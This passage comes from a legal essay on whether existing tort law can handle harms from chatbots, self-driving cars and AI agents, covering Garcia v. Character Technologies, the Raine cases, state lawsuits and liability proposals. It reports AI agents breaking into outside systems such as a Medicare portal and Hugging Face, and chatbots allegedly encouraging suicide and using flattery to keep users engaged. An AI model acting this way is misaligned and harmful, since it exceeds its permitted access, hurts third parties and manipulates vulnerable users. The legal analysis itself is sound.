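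She also suggests extending vicarious liability to whoever is best able to control an AI system. Air Canada tried to avoid this kind of responsibility after its chatbot promised a customer a discount he was not eligible for, arguing that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected the argument and ordered the airline to pay him about C$650.

Her third suggestion, market share liability, makes each company in an industry pay in proportion to its sales when nobody can tell whose product caused the harm. American courts developed it for lawsuits over the drug DES and have rarely used it since. It would add little to the chatbot lawsuits, because users normally know which chatbot they used. Lior shows that judges could reach sensible results with existing doctrines, but she doesn't show that they will.

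Ramakrishnan would rely mainly on negligence. An AI developer can cause harm without selling anything, by using a dangerous model internally or by letting it be stolen. Negligence covers both cases, but products liability generally does not. Negligence also lets a court consider everyone a model affects, whereas products liability concentrates on consumers and the finished product. If a developer's model is safe for its customers, but the company skipped a security check that would have kept it away from criminals, a jury asked whether the product was defective might overlook the skipped check.

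Still, products liability may suit an ordinary chatbot better than this suggests, because a company has released a finished app to consumers and one of them has been hurt. Plaintiffs usually make both kinds of claim and let the court decide which apply.

### *Garcia*: is an app a product?

The most important ruling so far is *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida. Character Technologies runs Character.AI, an app for talking to chatbots that play characters. Sewell Setzer III began using it in April 2023, when he was fourteen. According to his mother, Megan Garcia, he became addicted to the app and fell in love with a chatbot based on a *Game of Thrones* character. His therapist did not know about the app and blamed social media. Sewell died by suicide in February 2024, moments after the chatbot asked him to come home to it.

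Garcia sued the company, its two founders and Google. The defendants asked Judge Anne Conway to dismiss the case. At that stage a judge must assume the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and decide whether they would support a legal claim. Conway's order of 21 May 2025 therefore contains no findings about what caused Sewell's death.

The defendants argued that Character.AI was not a product. Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* reports that Conway answered that it was one so far as Garcia complained of defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". She reasoned that the harmful conversations were possible only because of the alleged design defects.

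Courts had drawn a similar line for books. In 1991 a federal appeals court heard the case of two people who had relied on a mushroom encyclopedia, eaten poisonous mushrooms and needed liver transplants. It held that products liability covered the physical book but not the information in it. That line is harder to draw for a chatbot. Failing to check users' ages is clearly a matter of design, and a single bad sentence looks like expression. But Garcia also complained that the characters insisted they were real people, which involves both, because the company's design choices produced the behaviour and the user experienced it entirely as words.

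### Is a chatbot's output speech?

The defendants' broadest argument was that the First Amendment barred every claim. A chatbot has no constitutional rights, but its users have a right to receive speech. Conway let Character Technologies rely on that right, much as the US Supreme Court once let a beer seller assert the rights of young men barred by law from buying its beer.

The judge was "not prepared" to hold at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech. The defendants had compared it with video games and social media, which the First Amendment protects, without explaining why the comparison held. Video games are protected because they communicate ideas through features such as plot and dialogue. It is less clear that anyone is communicating an idea when a model produces a reply that no person wrote or foresaw.

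Critics thought Conway had moved too quickly. The free-speech group FIRE calls her analysis cursory in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* and argues that the First Amendment has barred similar claims against other media for decades. A commentary from the think tank AEI warns that developers will build fewer AI tools if other courts decide that chatbot output is not speech. The critics have a good point that listeners can learn from a text regardless of who or what wrote it. But even a ruling that the output is speech need not end such a lawsuit, because a company's carelessness about age checks need not involve speech.

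If the Constitution protects a chatbot's replies, existing law could limit new statutes as well as lawsuits. A legislature can't remove a constitutional protection by passing an AI liability law.

### Who owed a duty?

Conway also found that Garcia had adequately alleged a duty of care, relying on allegations that the defendants knew about the dangers. Futurism reports that she dismissed the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress. She postponed deciding whether a Florida court had jurisdiction over the founders.

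Google was a less obvious defendant because it did not run the app. Garcia alleged that Google had contributed technology to the underlying model and supplied the specialised computing power the model needed. Conway held that, if this was true, Google could be liable for making a component and helping to build it into a defective product.

Conway also allowed a claim that Google had knowingly assisted Character Technologies' wrongdoing, which required actual knowledge that the app was defective. The plaintiff alleged that Google employees had studied the danger of people reading too much into a chatbot's words, and that in 2021 the company had refused to release an earlier chatbot publicly, citing its safety policies. Conway thought these allegations could support an inference that Google knew the app was defective.

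Her order showed that a court could apply tort law to a chatbot without a new statute. But it was one trial judge's preliminary ruling under Florida law, and other judges need not follow it. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, warned that such early wins may offer plaintiffs "false hope".

### What the settlements left undecided

In January 2026, before a jury had heard *Garcia*, Character.AI and Google agreed to settle it and four related lawsuits from Florida, Texas, Colorado and New York. The agreement ended the families' litigation without deciding whether the app was defective, whether it caused Sewell's death, or whether its output was speech. It also meant that no appeals court could review Conway's reasoning.

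Cases like this often settle because a settlement can leave both sides better off than a trial. Suppose a family has a 40 per cent chance of winning $10 million, and a trial would cost each side $1 million. The family can expect to gain $3 million from a trial and the company can expect to lose $5 million, so any payment between those figures is better for both. A company that faces twenty similar lawsuits may pay even more, because a defeat would help the other plaintiffs.

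Settlement therefore helps many families but hinders the development of the law. The Therac-25 settlements had the same drawback. If chatbot companies keep settling the strongest claims, courts will mostly decide the weaker ones, and those precedents could make the law look less favourable to victims than it is.

### *Raine* and the California cases

The parents of Adam Raine, a sixteen-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI in San Francisco in August 2025, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him. OpenAI denied liability that November, arguing that Adam had misused the product in breach of its terms and that ChatGPT had directed him more than 100 times to seek help.

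These arguments resemble the old defences against railway workers, but modern courts are less harsh on victims. In California, a victim's carelessness reduces damages rather than defeating the claim. A manufacturer must also expect some misuse, especially if it knows that teenagers use its product. The repeated advice to seek help is better evidence for OpenAI, though a jury might ask why the conversations continued after a hundred warnings.

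In February 2026 a judge in San Francisco agreed to coordinate *Raine* with eleven other cases against OpenAI. MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) reports that he suspended the cases until a trial judge took over. Coordination lets one judge decide questions the cases share, but it does not settle whether ChatGPT is defective. On 1 December, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* described the families as still finding out whether the law could hold OpenAI responsible.

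The plaintiffs' motion discussed eight of the cases. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), five of these included wrongful-death claims, and the dead ranged in age from 16 to 48. Only two of the eight cases involved minors, so even perfect age checks would not have prevented most of the alleged deaths.

More recent plaintiffs complain of bad medical advice. In July 2026 a Florida pastor sued over advice that he says made him delay treatment until he had a massive blood clot in his lungs. In October the parents of a woman with epilepsy sued over her death. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports that they allege ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing her anti-seizure medicine and was in effect practising medicine without a licence.

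If the allegations are true, causation may be easier to prove in these medical cases than after a suicide, because a doctor can testify about what happens when an epileptic patient stops taking a particular drug. It is harder to decide what standard to apply. A doctor who designed a dangerous schedule would be negligent, but someone who writes a medical book usually owes readers no such duty. A chatbot gives individual advice, as a doctor does, but its developer, like the writer of a book, has never met the millions of people who receive it.

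### When a user hurts somebody else

Some of the victims never used the chatbot. In August 2025, Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. Her estate alleges that ChatGPT reinforced his delusions, including a belief that she was spying on him. His own estate has also sued OpenAI, in federal court. In April 2026, Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reported that Judge Richard Seeborg had ruled that the similar case in state court was not a reason to dismiss or pause the federal one. He did not decide whether OpenAI was liable for either death.

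After *MacPherson*, Adams's lack of a contract with OpenAI is no obstacle, but courts usually do not require people to prevent or warn about a stranger's crimes. California's highest court made an exception in 1976 for therapists whose patients threaten somebody, but a Florida appeals court refused to follow it in 1991.

That rule is central to a case over the mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. A widow alleges that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack that killed her husband. In September 2026 OpenAI asked a federal court to dismiss her case. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that the company argued it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone. The widow replied in October that the First Amendment did not protect OpenAI's conduct.

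OpenAI's argument is strong if its only mistake was failing to notice a dangerous user. Suppose a billion people use a chatbot and 100 of them are planning an attack. An automatic monitor that catches 90 of the 100 and wrongly flags one in 10,000 other users would produce about 100,000 false alarms. The police could not investigate them all, so it is far from clear that reasonable care requires a warning each time. The argument is weaker if ChatGPT gave the gunman useful help. The widow would then be complaining about something OpenAI's product did, and the company could have made the chatbot refuse without identifying the user or calling anyone.

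Courts can sometimes act before anyone is hurt. In April 2026 a woman told a San Francisco court that her former boyfriend would use ChatGPT to plan violence against her. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* reports that the judge kept his account blocked and ordered OpenAI to give her lawyers his chat logs. The court could do this because she already knew who was threatening her. Most future victims don't know who will harm them, so such orders cannot replace general safety rules.

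### The states sue

On 1 June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Stan, 2026) describes an 83-page complaint in which the state alleges that ChatGPT contributed to mass shootings and suicides. Florida also wants to hold OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable.

Eight more states filed separate but coordinated lawsuits on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. They mainly allege that OpenAI falsely claimed its products were safe, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). The states also allege that the company collected children's data without proper consent and used flattery and imitation of human emotion to keep people engaged. Iowa also makes a claim about OpenAI's testing of AI agents. These were all still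 allegations, and courts in nine states may end up considering them in parallel.

The states rely heavily on consumer protection law. Unlike a tort plaintiff, a state can usually win by proving that a company misled the public, without showing that a particular falsehood injured a particular person. If OpenAI said that ChatGPT was safe for children while knowing otherwise, that could be illegal even if no child was harmed. But penalties normally go to the state, so a victory might do little for injured users.

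Dickinson counts consumer protection statutes as part of the general law he considers sufficient, and he is right that courts can use them without an AI statute. But most states passed these statutes in the 1960s and 1970s, partly because ordinary fraud was too hard to prove. Legislatures added them to the common law and wrote them for consumers rather than for one technology, so they support Dickinson's preference for general rules more than his faith in judges.

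### Harms that tort law handles badly

The limits on negligence claims for purely financial losses protect software makers, but they can also leave victims of AI without a remedy. Ramakrishnan imagines an AI sales agent that defrauds a customer because its developer was careless. A human seller who did the same would have committed fraud, but the customer cannot sue the AI agent because it is not a legal person, and the developer may have owed the customer no duty of care.

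The Air Canada case shows that the gap is only partial. The airline, which deployed the chatbot, was responsible for information it gave its own customer, so he could recover his money from the airline. He might have had much more trouble suing whoever built the chatbot. A customer could be left without a remedy if the deployer had gone bankrupt, or if the chatbot's false information had reached them second-hand.

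Emotional harm raises a similar problem. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a chatbot that has sexual conversations with a child and causes severe distress but no physical injury. Under ordinary negligence law, the developer may not be liable, even if the distress was foreseeable. Ramakrishnan would let courts borrow duties from criminal law and from torts such as fraud, so that developers would have to take care not to release AI systems that do things a person could not lawfully do. This would be sensible, but also a large change to negligence law.

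Three of the eight cases in the California plaintiffs' motion did not include a wrongful death claim, and these may show more about the limits of existing law than the death cases do. Judges could narrow the gap in existing law themselves by allowing claims for delusions and breakdowns without physical injury. If they dismiss those claims, a legislature would have to decide whether such injuries deserve compensation.

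Existing law has even more trouble with harm spread thinly over many people. Suppose 100 users of a health chatbot would have suffered serious heart damage anyway, and bad advice raises the number to 110. The chatbot caused 10 injuries, but nobody knows which ones. The chance that it caused any given patient's injury is only 9 per cent, and a court normally requires more than 50 per cent. The developer would pay nobody unless chat logs or medical records showed which patients had acted on the advice. A state could still sue to punish misleading safety claims, but that would not identify those patients.

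The states also complain about damage to users' critical thinking. This damage would be extremely difficult to measure in one person, let alone price. Schools and regulators can respond to evidence about whole populations, so their action would be much more useful here than an individual lawsuit.

### How the two forms of the claim stand

The weaker form of the claim, that existing law already applies to AI, is mostly right for deaths and physical injuries. *Garcia* survived a motion to dismiss without a special AI statute, and *Walters* shows that a court can also apply old law and find for the developer. The claim is much less secure in suits against developers over purely financial or emotional losses, and it doesn't settle how much protection the First Amendment gives to chatbots.

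The strong form of the claim, that existing law needs no additions, is still unproven. Garcia filed her lawsuit in October 2024, so judges have had little more than two years to adapt. Judges took far longer to abandon privity, so it would be unfair to call the common law a failure already. But Dickinson expects judges to improve the rules through a series of decisions, which they can't do if the important cases settle first. The coordinated California cases offer a better opportunity, because one judge can answer the same legal question for many plaintiffs.

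Ramakrishnan's more basic objection to relying on tort law alone is that it can discourage developers from looking for dangers in their models. Developers know the most about their models, and society depends on them to investigate, but a company that does so creates documents that a plaintiff can later use against it, as Garcia did with Google's research. The law partly offsets this by treating a failure to test as negligence, but the plaintiff must then show what the missing test would have found. Ramakrishnan concludes that a regulator or an independent expert should be able to make developers investigate before anyone is hurt.

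## Machines that act on their own: self-driving cars and AI agents, 2018–2026

Chatbots mostly cause harm through what people do after reading their replies, but self-driving cars and AI agents act on their own. An AI agent plans and takes actions towards a goal with little human direction. It can delete files, spend money or log in to other people's computers, just as a self-driving car can steer and brake. The history of older machines is still a good guide to self-driving cars, because the injuries are familiar and a company or an insurer can usually pay for them, but it is a much weaker guide to agents.

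### Uber's test car

A car that Uber was testing was driving itself in Tempe, Arizona, on the night of 18 March 2018 when it hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. An Uber employee, Rafaela Vasquez, sat behind the wheel to take over if something went wrong.

The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates major accidents for the US government, found that the car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when she was roughly 350 feet away. The software classified her at different moments as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and after each change it stopped using its record of her earlier movement. Uber had not designed it to account for pedestrians outside marked crossings. The company had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking while the computer was driving, and had recently cut the crew of each test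 car from two people to one. Vasquez had spent about a third of the trip looking down, mostly at her phone.

A court could have held Uber liable under existing law. Uber employed Vasquez, so it was vicariously liable if she was careless, and its own decisions about braking, staffing and pedestrians were ordinary evidence of negligence. Uber settled with Herzberg's family within two weeks.

Prosecutors declined to charge Uber in 2019. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls such an outcome a "moral crumple zone", in which the nearest human absorbs the blame for a system they barely controlled, as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash. The term only partly fits Vasquez, because her main task was to watch the road. But Uber had created a job in which a person did almost nothing for hours and then had a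 few seconds to react.

### Tesla and the driver who dropped his phone

In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. Autopilot steers and controls the car's speed, but the driver has to keep watching the road. McGee dropped his phone and looked down for it. The car went through a stop sign at about 60 miles an hour and hit a parked SUV. Naibel Benavides Leon and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside it. The crash killed her and seriously injured him.

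Her family and Angulo settled with McGee and sued Tesla in a federal court in Miami. They argued that Tesla should have stopped drivers from using Autopilot on roads it was not designed for, and that the company's marketing encouraged people to trust the system too much. Tesla answered that McGee alone was to blame. He had been pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's speed control.

In August 2025 the jury assigned 33 per cent of the fault to Tesla and 67 per cent to McGee, and valued the victims' losses at $129 million. In Florida a defendant generally pays only its own share, so Tesla owed about $42.6 million for those losses. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which punish a defendant rather than compensate a victim. Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026. Tesla had already said it would appeal.

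The size of the award is unusual. Two California juries cleared Tesla in Autopilot cases in 2023, and the company has settled others. The division of fault is more informative because it shows how much a manufacturer's liability depends on whether a human driver shares the blame. If the same car had been driverless, the jury could not have assigned two thirds of the fault to McGee, and Tesla could have owed the full $129 million in compensation.

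### When nobody is driving

In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. Cruise reportedly paid her between $8 million and $12 million. California suspended the company's permits within weeks, accusing it of withholding video of the dragging, and General Motors stopped funding the taxis in December 2024. The victim could recover damages from Cruise even though the other driver had fled, but the state's suspension, rather than her claim, took the cars off the road.

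Traffic law was less ready for cars without drivers. In September 2025 police in San Bruno, California, stopped a driverless taxi run by Waymo, Google's sister company, for an illegal U-turn. They could not write a ticket because there was no driver to receive it. Since July 2026 a new state law has let officers send the company a notice instead.

Britain decided who would pay for accidents caused by self-driving cars before such cars were in common use. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, if an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer must compensate the people injured, including whoever is in the driving seat. The victim has to show that the car caused the accident, but not that anybody was careless or that the software was defective. The insurer can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer or anyone else who was responsible.

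This is useful because an insurer can spread the cost of proving a defect over many claims. It makes no sense for a pedestrian with a £30,000 injury to sue the manufacturer if proving a software defect would take £50,000 of expert evidence. But an insurer that has paid a hundred similar claims, £3 million in all, can easily justify spending £50,000 to find out whether one fault caused them.

The Act has exceptions. For example, an insurer can refuse to pay an owner who was hurt because they skipped an update they knew was critical to safety, though it must still compensate other people. The Act has been used very little, because it covers only cars that the government recognises as able to drive themselves, and the government does not plan to have its full approval system running until late 2027.

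Germany had to change its law even less. Its 1909 statute already made a car's keeper liable without proof that the driver was careless, so it mattered little whether the driver was a person or a computer. In 2017 the legislature kept that rule and doubled the limit on damages for automated cars. Autonomy causes the most legal difficulty where compensation depends on a driver's negligence, as it does in most of the United States.

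### Two forecasts

Gifford's model led him to expect no-fault compensation for self-driving cars. In 2019 Abraham and Rabin proposed a version in which manufacturers would pay into a fund that compensated anyone injured in the operation of a highly automated vehicle, whether or not the vehicle was defective. In exchange, victims would give up the right to sue the manufacturer. The scheme would begin only when highly automated vehicles made up about a quarter of registered vehicles.

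No American state has adopted either idea. Someone hit by a Waymo taxi uses the same negligence and products liability law as someone hit by a bus with bad brakes. This suggests that Gifford's forecast was at least early. It doesn't refute Abraham and Rabin, since driverless cars are still far less than one per cent of American vehicles.

One reason is that there have been few injuries. Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re compared 25.3 million miles of driverless travel with insurance records for human drivers. They counted two bodily injury claims, compared with the 26 expected from human drivers over the same distance. Waymo helped write the study and chooses where its cars operate, so the true gap may be smaller, but it would have to be far smaller to change the conclusion. Waymo can settle two claims, so it does not face the pressure that led American employers to accept workers' compensation.

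A no-fault scheme could still become attractive if driverless cars spread and minor claims multiply. The British rule seems easier to copy, because drivers already buy insurance and victims keep their right to full damages.

### Agents in other people's computers

Cars can hurt people in fairly few ways, but the AI agents that caused alarm in 2026 did much more varied things. LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* lists several incidents. A group of 700 OpenAI agents hacked into secure systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Other OpenAI agents took over a German wiki to use as a message board, and leaked images belonging to 53 ChatGPT users. Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its Claude models got into outside systems without permission during testing, and Google revealed that its Gemini model had hacked three companies.

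In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a non-public portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government did not learn of it until September, as Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

The American government has relied mainly on liability. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the former White House adviser David Sacks argue that existing liability law would work better than new rules. Their position is close to the strong form of the claim that existing law is enough. In October a White House task force told AI companies to disclose incidents immediately and repair any harm, but did not specify what would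 happen if they didn't.

Legal experts told Eastland that existing law may not be strong enough, and that few precedents show who pays for the damage a rogue agent causes or how careful a developer has to be. The hard questions are what the developer could foresee, whether anyone intended the harm, and who controlled the agent.

### Foreseeing the kind of harm but not the act

A defendant can be liable for negligence even if it could not have predicted exactly how an accident would happen. A developer whose agents have already entered one company's computers without permission can foresee that they may enter another's. After the incidents of 2026, any major developer would find it hard to argue that this kind of harm was unforeseeable.

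It is harder to say what the developer should have done. Suppose an agent performs 10 million tasks a month and breaks into somebody's computer in one of every million. The developer can expect about ten break-ins a month but can't predict any particular one. If each does $20,000 of damage, a monitoring system that costs $50,000 a month and prevents six of the ten would avert $120,000 of harm, so operating without one is negligent under Hand's formula.

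That still leaves four break-ins a month and $80,000 of damage. Under negligence, a developer that has installed the monitor owes nothing for these, and the victims bear the loss, as did the victims of a boiler owner who had fitted a safety valve. But engineers eventually learned which boiler seams cracked, whereas the next version of an agent may fail in ways the previous one did not. A monitor that stops six break-ins out of ten this month may stop fewer after the developer retrains the model.

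In an early American car case, Mrs Lewis's lawyers compared the car to a ferocious animal, and the Georgia judges answered that the danger lay in the people who drove cars. The developer of an AI agent cannot give that answer, because an agent that chooses its own steps has no driver in this sense. The comparison matters because even a dog's owner is often strictly liable if the dog has bitten before. It is imperfect, though, because courts are slower to impose strict liability on a valuable activity, and agents can do valuable work that animals cannot, such as writing software for hospitals.

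### Harm that nobody intended

Some wrongs require intent. A person who deliberately uses somebody else's password to read their files may commit a crime and several torts. An AI agent can do the same while trying to finish a report for a user who never mentioned passwords. Neither the user nor the developer intended the break-in. The agent may have planned it carefully, but it is not a legal person, so it cannot be sued or prosecuted.

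*Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) explains that the main American hacking law requires proof of intent. Law professor Gabriel Weil worries that an AI agent could do something that would be a crime if a person did it, and that today nobody might be liable.

The gap is narrower for physical injuries. If a careless developer releases an agent that shuts down a hospital's ventilators, the patients' families can sue for negligence without proving intent. The gap is widest for stolen data and money, where negligence law often gives no remedy and victims normally rely on the intentional torts.

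Lawyers sometimes try to close this gap by arguing that a person intends whatever they know is substantially certain to happen. The developer in the earlier example knows that about ten break-ins will happen every month. But American courts are unlikely to accept this argument, because it would also make car manufacturers murderers, since they know that some of their cars will kill people. The American Law Institute's *Restatement* suggests limiting the argument to defendants who know they will harm a particular person or someone in a small, local group.

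Contract law has dealt with autonomy more easily. Nearly every American state has adopted a 1999 uniform statute that lets two computer programs make a binding contract without human review. A business that set up such a program cannot get out of a purchase by saying the program chose it. That rule works because the business wanted the program to make contracts. It's less obvious that a user who asked an agent for a report should be liable for a break-in the agent commits while preparing it.

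### Who had control?

Uber built the self-driving system, owned the car and employed the person inside it. Responsibility for an AI agent is usually more divided. According to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), it might be split among the company that made the model, a cloud provider, the business that customised and deployed the agent, and the user who gave it a task. Responsibility is even harder to assign when a business builds the agent on an open model that anyone can download.

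Suppose a clinic gives an AI agent an administrator's password to tidy up its appointment system, and the agent deletes another clinic's records on the same server. The developer could have trained the agent not to touch records outside its task, which would have protected every customer. The clinic could have given the agent a password that worked only on the clinic's own records, which would have cost almost nothing. Since both could have prevented the loss, it makes sense for both to bear some of it. Courts can divide fault this way, but someone has to find out what each party did.

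Few statutes yet divide liability between the developers and deployers of AI systems. Colorado passed a law in 2026 that divides fault according to how much each contributed, but only for certain discrimination claims. In other cases, the contract between the two companies will often determine who finally pays. This is reasonable when both are large, but a small deployer such as a clinic will usually have to accept the developer's standard terms.

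*The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) compares ordinary tort liability for harms caused by AI agents with no-fault compensation and with immunity for companies that accept safeguards such as outside audits. No-fault compensation is attractive when control of an agent is divided, because the victim does not have to decide whom to blame. But it works best when injuries are easy to price. British workers' compensation could pay half of a worker's earnings whether a train or a loom had injured him. It is much harder to write a schedule of payments for deleted medical records, leaked photographs and fraudulent bank transfers.

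### Treating the agent as an employee

Vicarious liability already makes employers pay for employees' acts that the employers did not choose, so extending it to AI agents seems natural. A company would be liable for an agent's wrongs as it is for a clerk's. Without such a rule, a company might reduce its legal risk by replacing the clerk with an agent.

If a jury divided fault between an AI agent and its deployer, a court that treated the agent as an employee could add the agent's share to the deployer's (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026, *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*). The court did this for a human employee in *Spencer v. Johnson*, a Pennsylvania case in which the jury put 19 per cent of the fault on the employee and 45 per cent on the employer. The combined 64 per cent was above the state's 60 per cent threshold, so the victim could collect the entire award from the employer.

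Ramakrishnan rejects vicarious liability as the main answer for foundation models, partly because the doctrine applies only when one party works for another. A model that criminals have stolen is not working for its developer, so the doctrine would not cover it.

He also describes a baseline problem. An employer is liable for an accident only if the employee was careless, so a court must compare the employee's conduct with a reasonable person's. A careful human driver is a workable standard for a self-driving car, but it's much less clear what standard to use for an agent that reads 40,000 contracts in an hour and overlooks one clause that any lawyer would have noticed. The agent was careless compared with a lawyer reading that contract, but did very well compared with a team of tired lawyers who would have missed 200 other clauses. A court could compare it with other agents instead, but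 if they all rest on the same few models, they may share the same weakness. The old rule on trade custom, which protected the railroads, had the same flaw.

Ramakrishnan also warns of a "remedial black-hole problem" when an AI agent goes beyond its job. If a delivery driver robs a customer's neighbour, the employer will often escape liability because the robbery had nothing to do with the work, but the neighbour can still sue the driver. If an AI agent did something equally remote from its task, a court that applied the same limit would leave the victim with nobody to sue.

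These are good reasons not to rely on vicarious liability alone, although the black hole is partly a matter of choice, because judges created the limits on an employer's liability and could decide that everything an agent does counts as part of its work. The baseline problem is harder to solve. It doesn't arise when the agent does something no careful person would do, such as breaking into a health insurance portal, but much of the harm that agents cause will probably come from ordinary mistakes.

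### Giving agents legal duties

*Law-Following AI* (2025), by O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, argues that the law should impose duties on AI agents themselves without giving them rights or treating them as full legal persons. Developers would have to design agents that refuse to break important laws, even when a user tells them to.

The main legal advantage is that it would let courts treat the agent's own act as a wrong. If an agent has a duty not to enter computers without permission, a court can find that the agent broke that duty, whether or not any human intended the break-in, and then decide which company should pay.

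However, a duty on the agent achieves little without liability or regulation for its developers and users. An agent has no money and cannot go to prison, so somebody else has to pay if it disobeys or prove before its release that it usually obeys. Courts would also have to decide when an agent has the mental state that a crime requires, which might be fairly easy if it had written down a plan to get past a login page and nearly impossible if it had not.

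### California's bar

Since 1 January 2026, a California statute has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the AI autonomously caused the plaintiff's alleged harm. They can still dispute causation and foreseeability, or argue that someone else was at fault.

The statute removes a defense but does not create a new liability. If an agent wipes a shop's sales records, the developer can no longer defend itself by arguing that the agent acted independently. But the shop still has to prove that the developer owed it a duty and failed to take reasonable care, and the rule against recovery for purely financial loss may still defeat its claim. The developer can also make nearly the same argument by saying that nobody could have foreseen what the agent did.

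The excuse might not have worked often even without the statutory bar. Air Canada made a similar argument about its chatbot and lost, although no special statute ruled it out. The bar probably helps most by stopping defence lawyers from asking juries to blame an AI system, which cannot pay damages.

A model state bill published in July by the Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group, includes the same bar and adds rules about who pays. It treats the developer of a frontier model as the manufacturer, unless somebody else altered the model substantially and unforeseeably. A victim could collect full damages from any one of the liable developers, distributors and deployers, who would then divide the cost among themselves. The bill would also cancel contracts that pass a frontier developer's liability on to other businesses.

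### Where jurors put the blame

Jurors may blame the machine even if no lawyer suggests it. Nguyen and colleagues tested this with 199 Americans recruited online as mock jurors. Each read two of four stories about accidental harm: a fake kidnapping that used a cloned voice, a bad weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and lost business data. Participants first divided the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the person who used it and the AI system. They then learned that an AI system is not a legal person and divided the fault again among the other three.

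Of the 190 participants who passed the attention checks for both stories, 69 (36 per cent) assigned some of the fault to the AI at least once. Participants did so more often when the deployer had played some part in causing the harm. They assigned the AI a share in about 40 per cent of answers about the manuscript and 37 per cent about the lost data, compared with 16 per cent for the fake kidnapping and 10 per cent for the weight-loss plan. One person assigned 65 per cent of the fault to the AI for deleting the data without asking, and none to the company behind it. Participants who thought of AI systems as having minds were only slightly more likely, if at all, to blame them.

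The experiment's more important result is where the AI's share went. Three participants began with identical answers about the manuscript, giving 10 per cent to the victim, 40 to the deployer, 35 to the user and 15 to the AI. Their second answers were quite different. The table shows what these would mean for a victim with a $100,000 loss in a state where each defendant pays only its own share:

| Participant | Victim's fault | Deployer's fault | User's fault | Victim can recover | If the user has no money |
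|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10% | 55% | 35% | $90,000 | $55,000 |
| Second | 12% | 47% | 41% | $88,000 | $47,000 |
| Third | 25% | 30% | 45% | $75,000 | $30,000 |

The first participant moved the AI's whole share to the deployer, and the second spread it roughly in proportion to the original answers. The third reduced the deployer's share. In a state that still uses contributory negligence, the victim would recover nothing under any of the three answers.

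Participants blamed the AI in 97 of the answers that Nguyen and colleagues analysed. In 71 of these (73 per cent), some of the AI's share of the blame went to the victim, the user or both. Counting all 71 as unfair assumes that the deployer should take the AI's whole share. If the share should instead be divided proportionally, the blame shifted unfairly in 26 of 95 answers (27 per cent). The lower figure seems the better estimate of real bias, because many people would consider proportional sharing fair.

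Even 27 per cent may be too high. Everyone in the experiment lost the option of blaming the AI, so no comparison group repeated the task with that option still available. People often give slightly different percentages when they answer the same question twice. The participants also worked alone from a short text, whereas real jurors hear lawyers argue and have to agree with each other.

In the last stage, participants learned rules with thresholds where a small change in fault shifted large sums of money, and an on-screen calculator showed them the effect. They rarely moved their answers across a threshold, and those who did gave reasons other than the rule or the money.

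Nguyen and colleagues suggest letting victims collect their full compensation from any careless deployer or user of generative AI. In the example, the third participant's victim could then collect all $75,000 from the deployer, instead of $30,000, even if the user had no money. But the victim would still lose the $15,000 that came from the participant raising the victim's own fault from 10 to 25 per cent. A judge could reduce that problem by telling jurors at the start that the AI's conduct counts as the deployer's, at least in a state whose law treats it that way.

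### Liability without carelessness

Several members of Congress want to change the liability rule itself. *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reports that a bill on agents that hack, introduced by Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy, would expose both developers and operators to criminal and civil liability. Developers would be liable if they failed to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking abilities. The day before the bill became public, Hawley called for new AI regulation at a Senate hearing, which put him at odds with the White House and much of his party, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026).

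A week later Representative Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, writes that it would make it easier for third parties to sue developers over harm their agents cause. Stanciuc explains that a developer would be responsible even if it had taken reasonable care.

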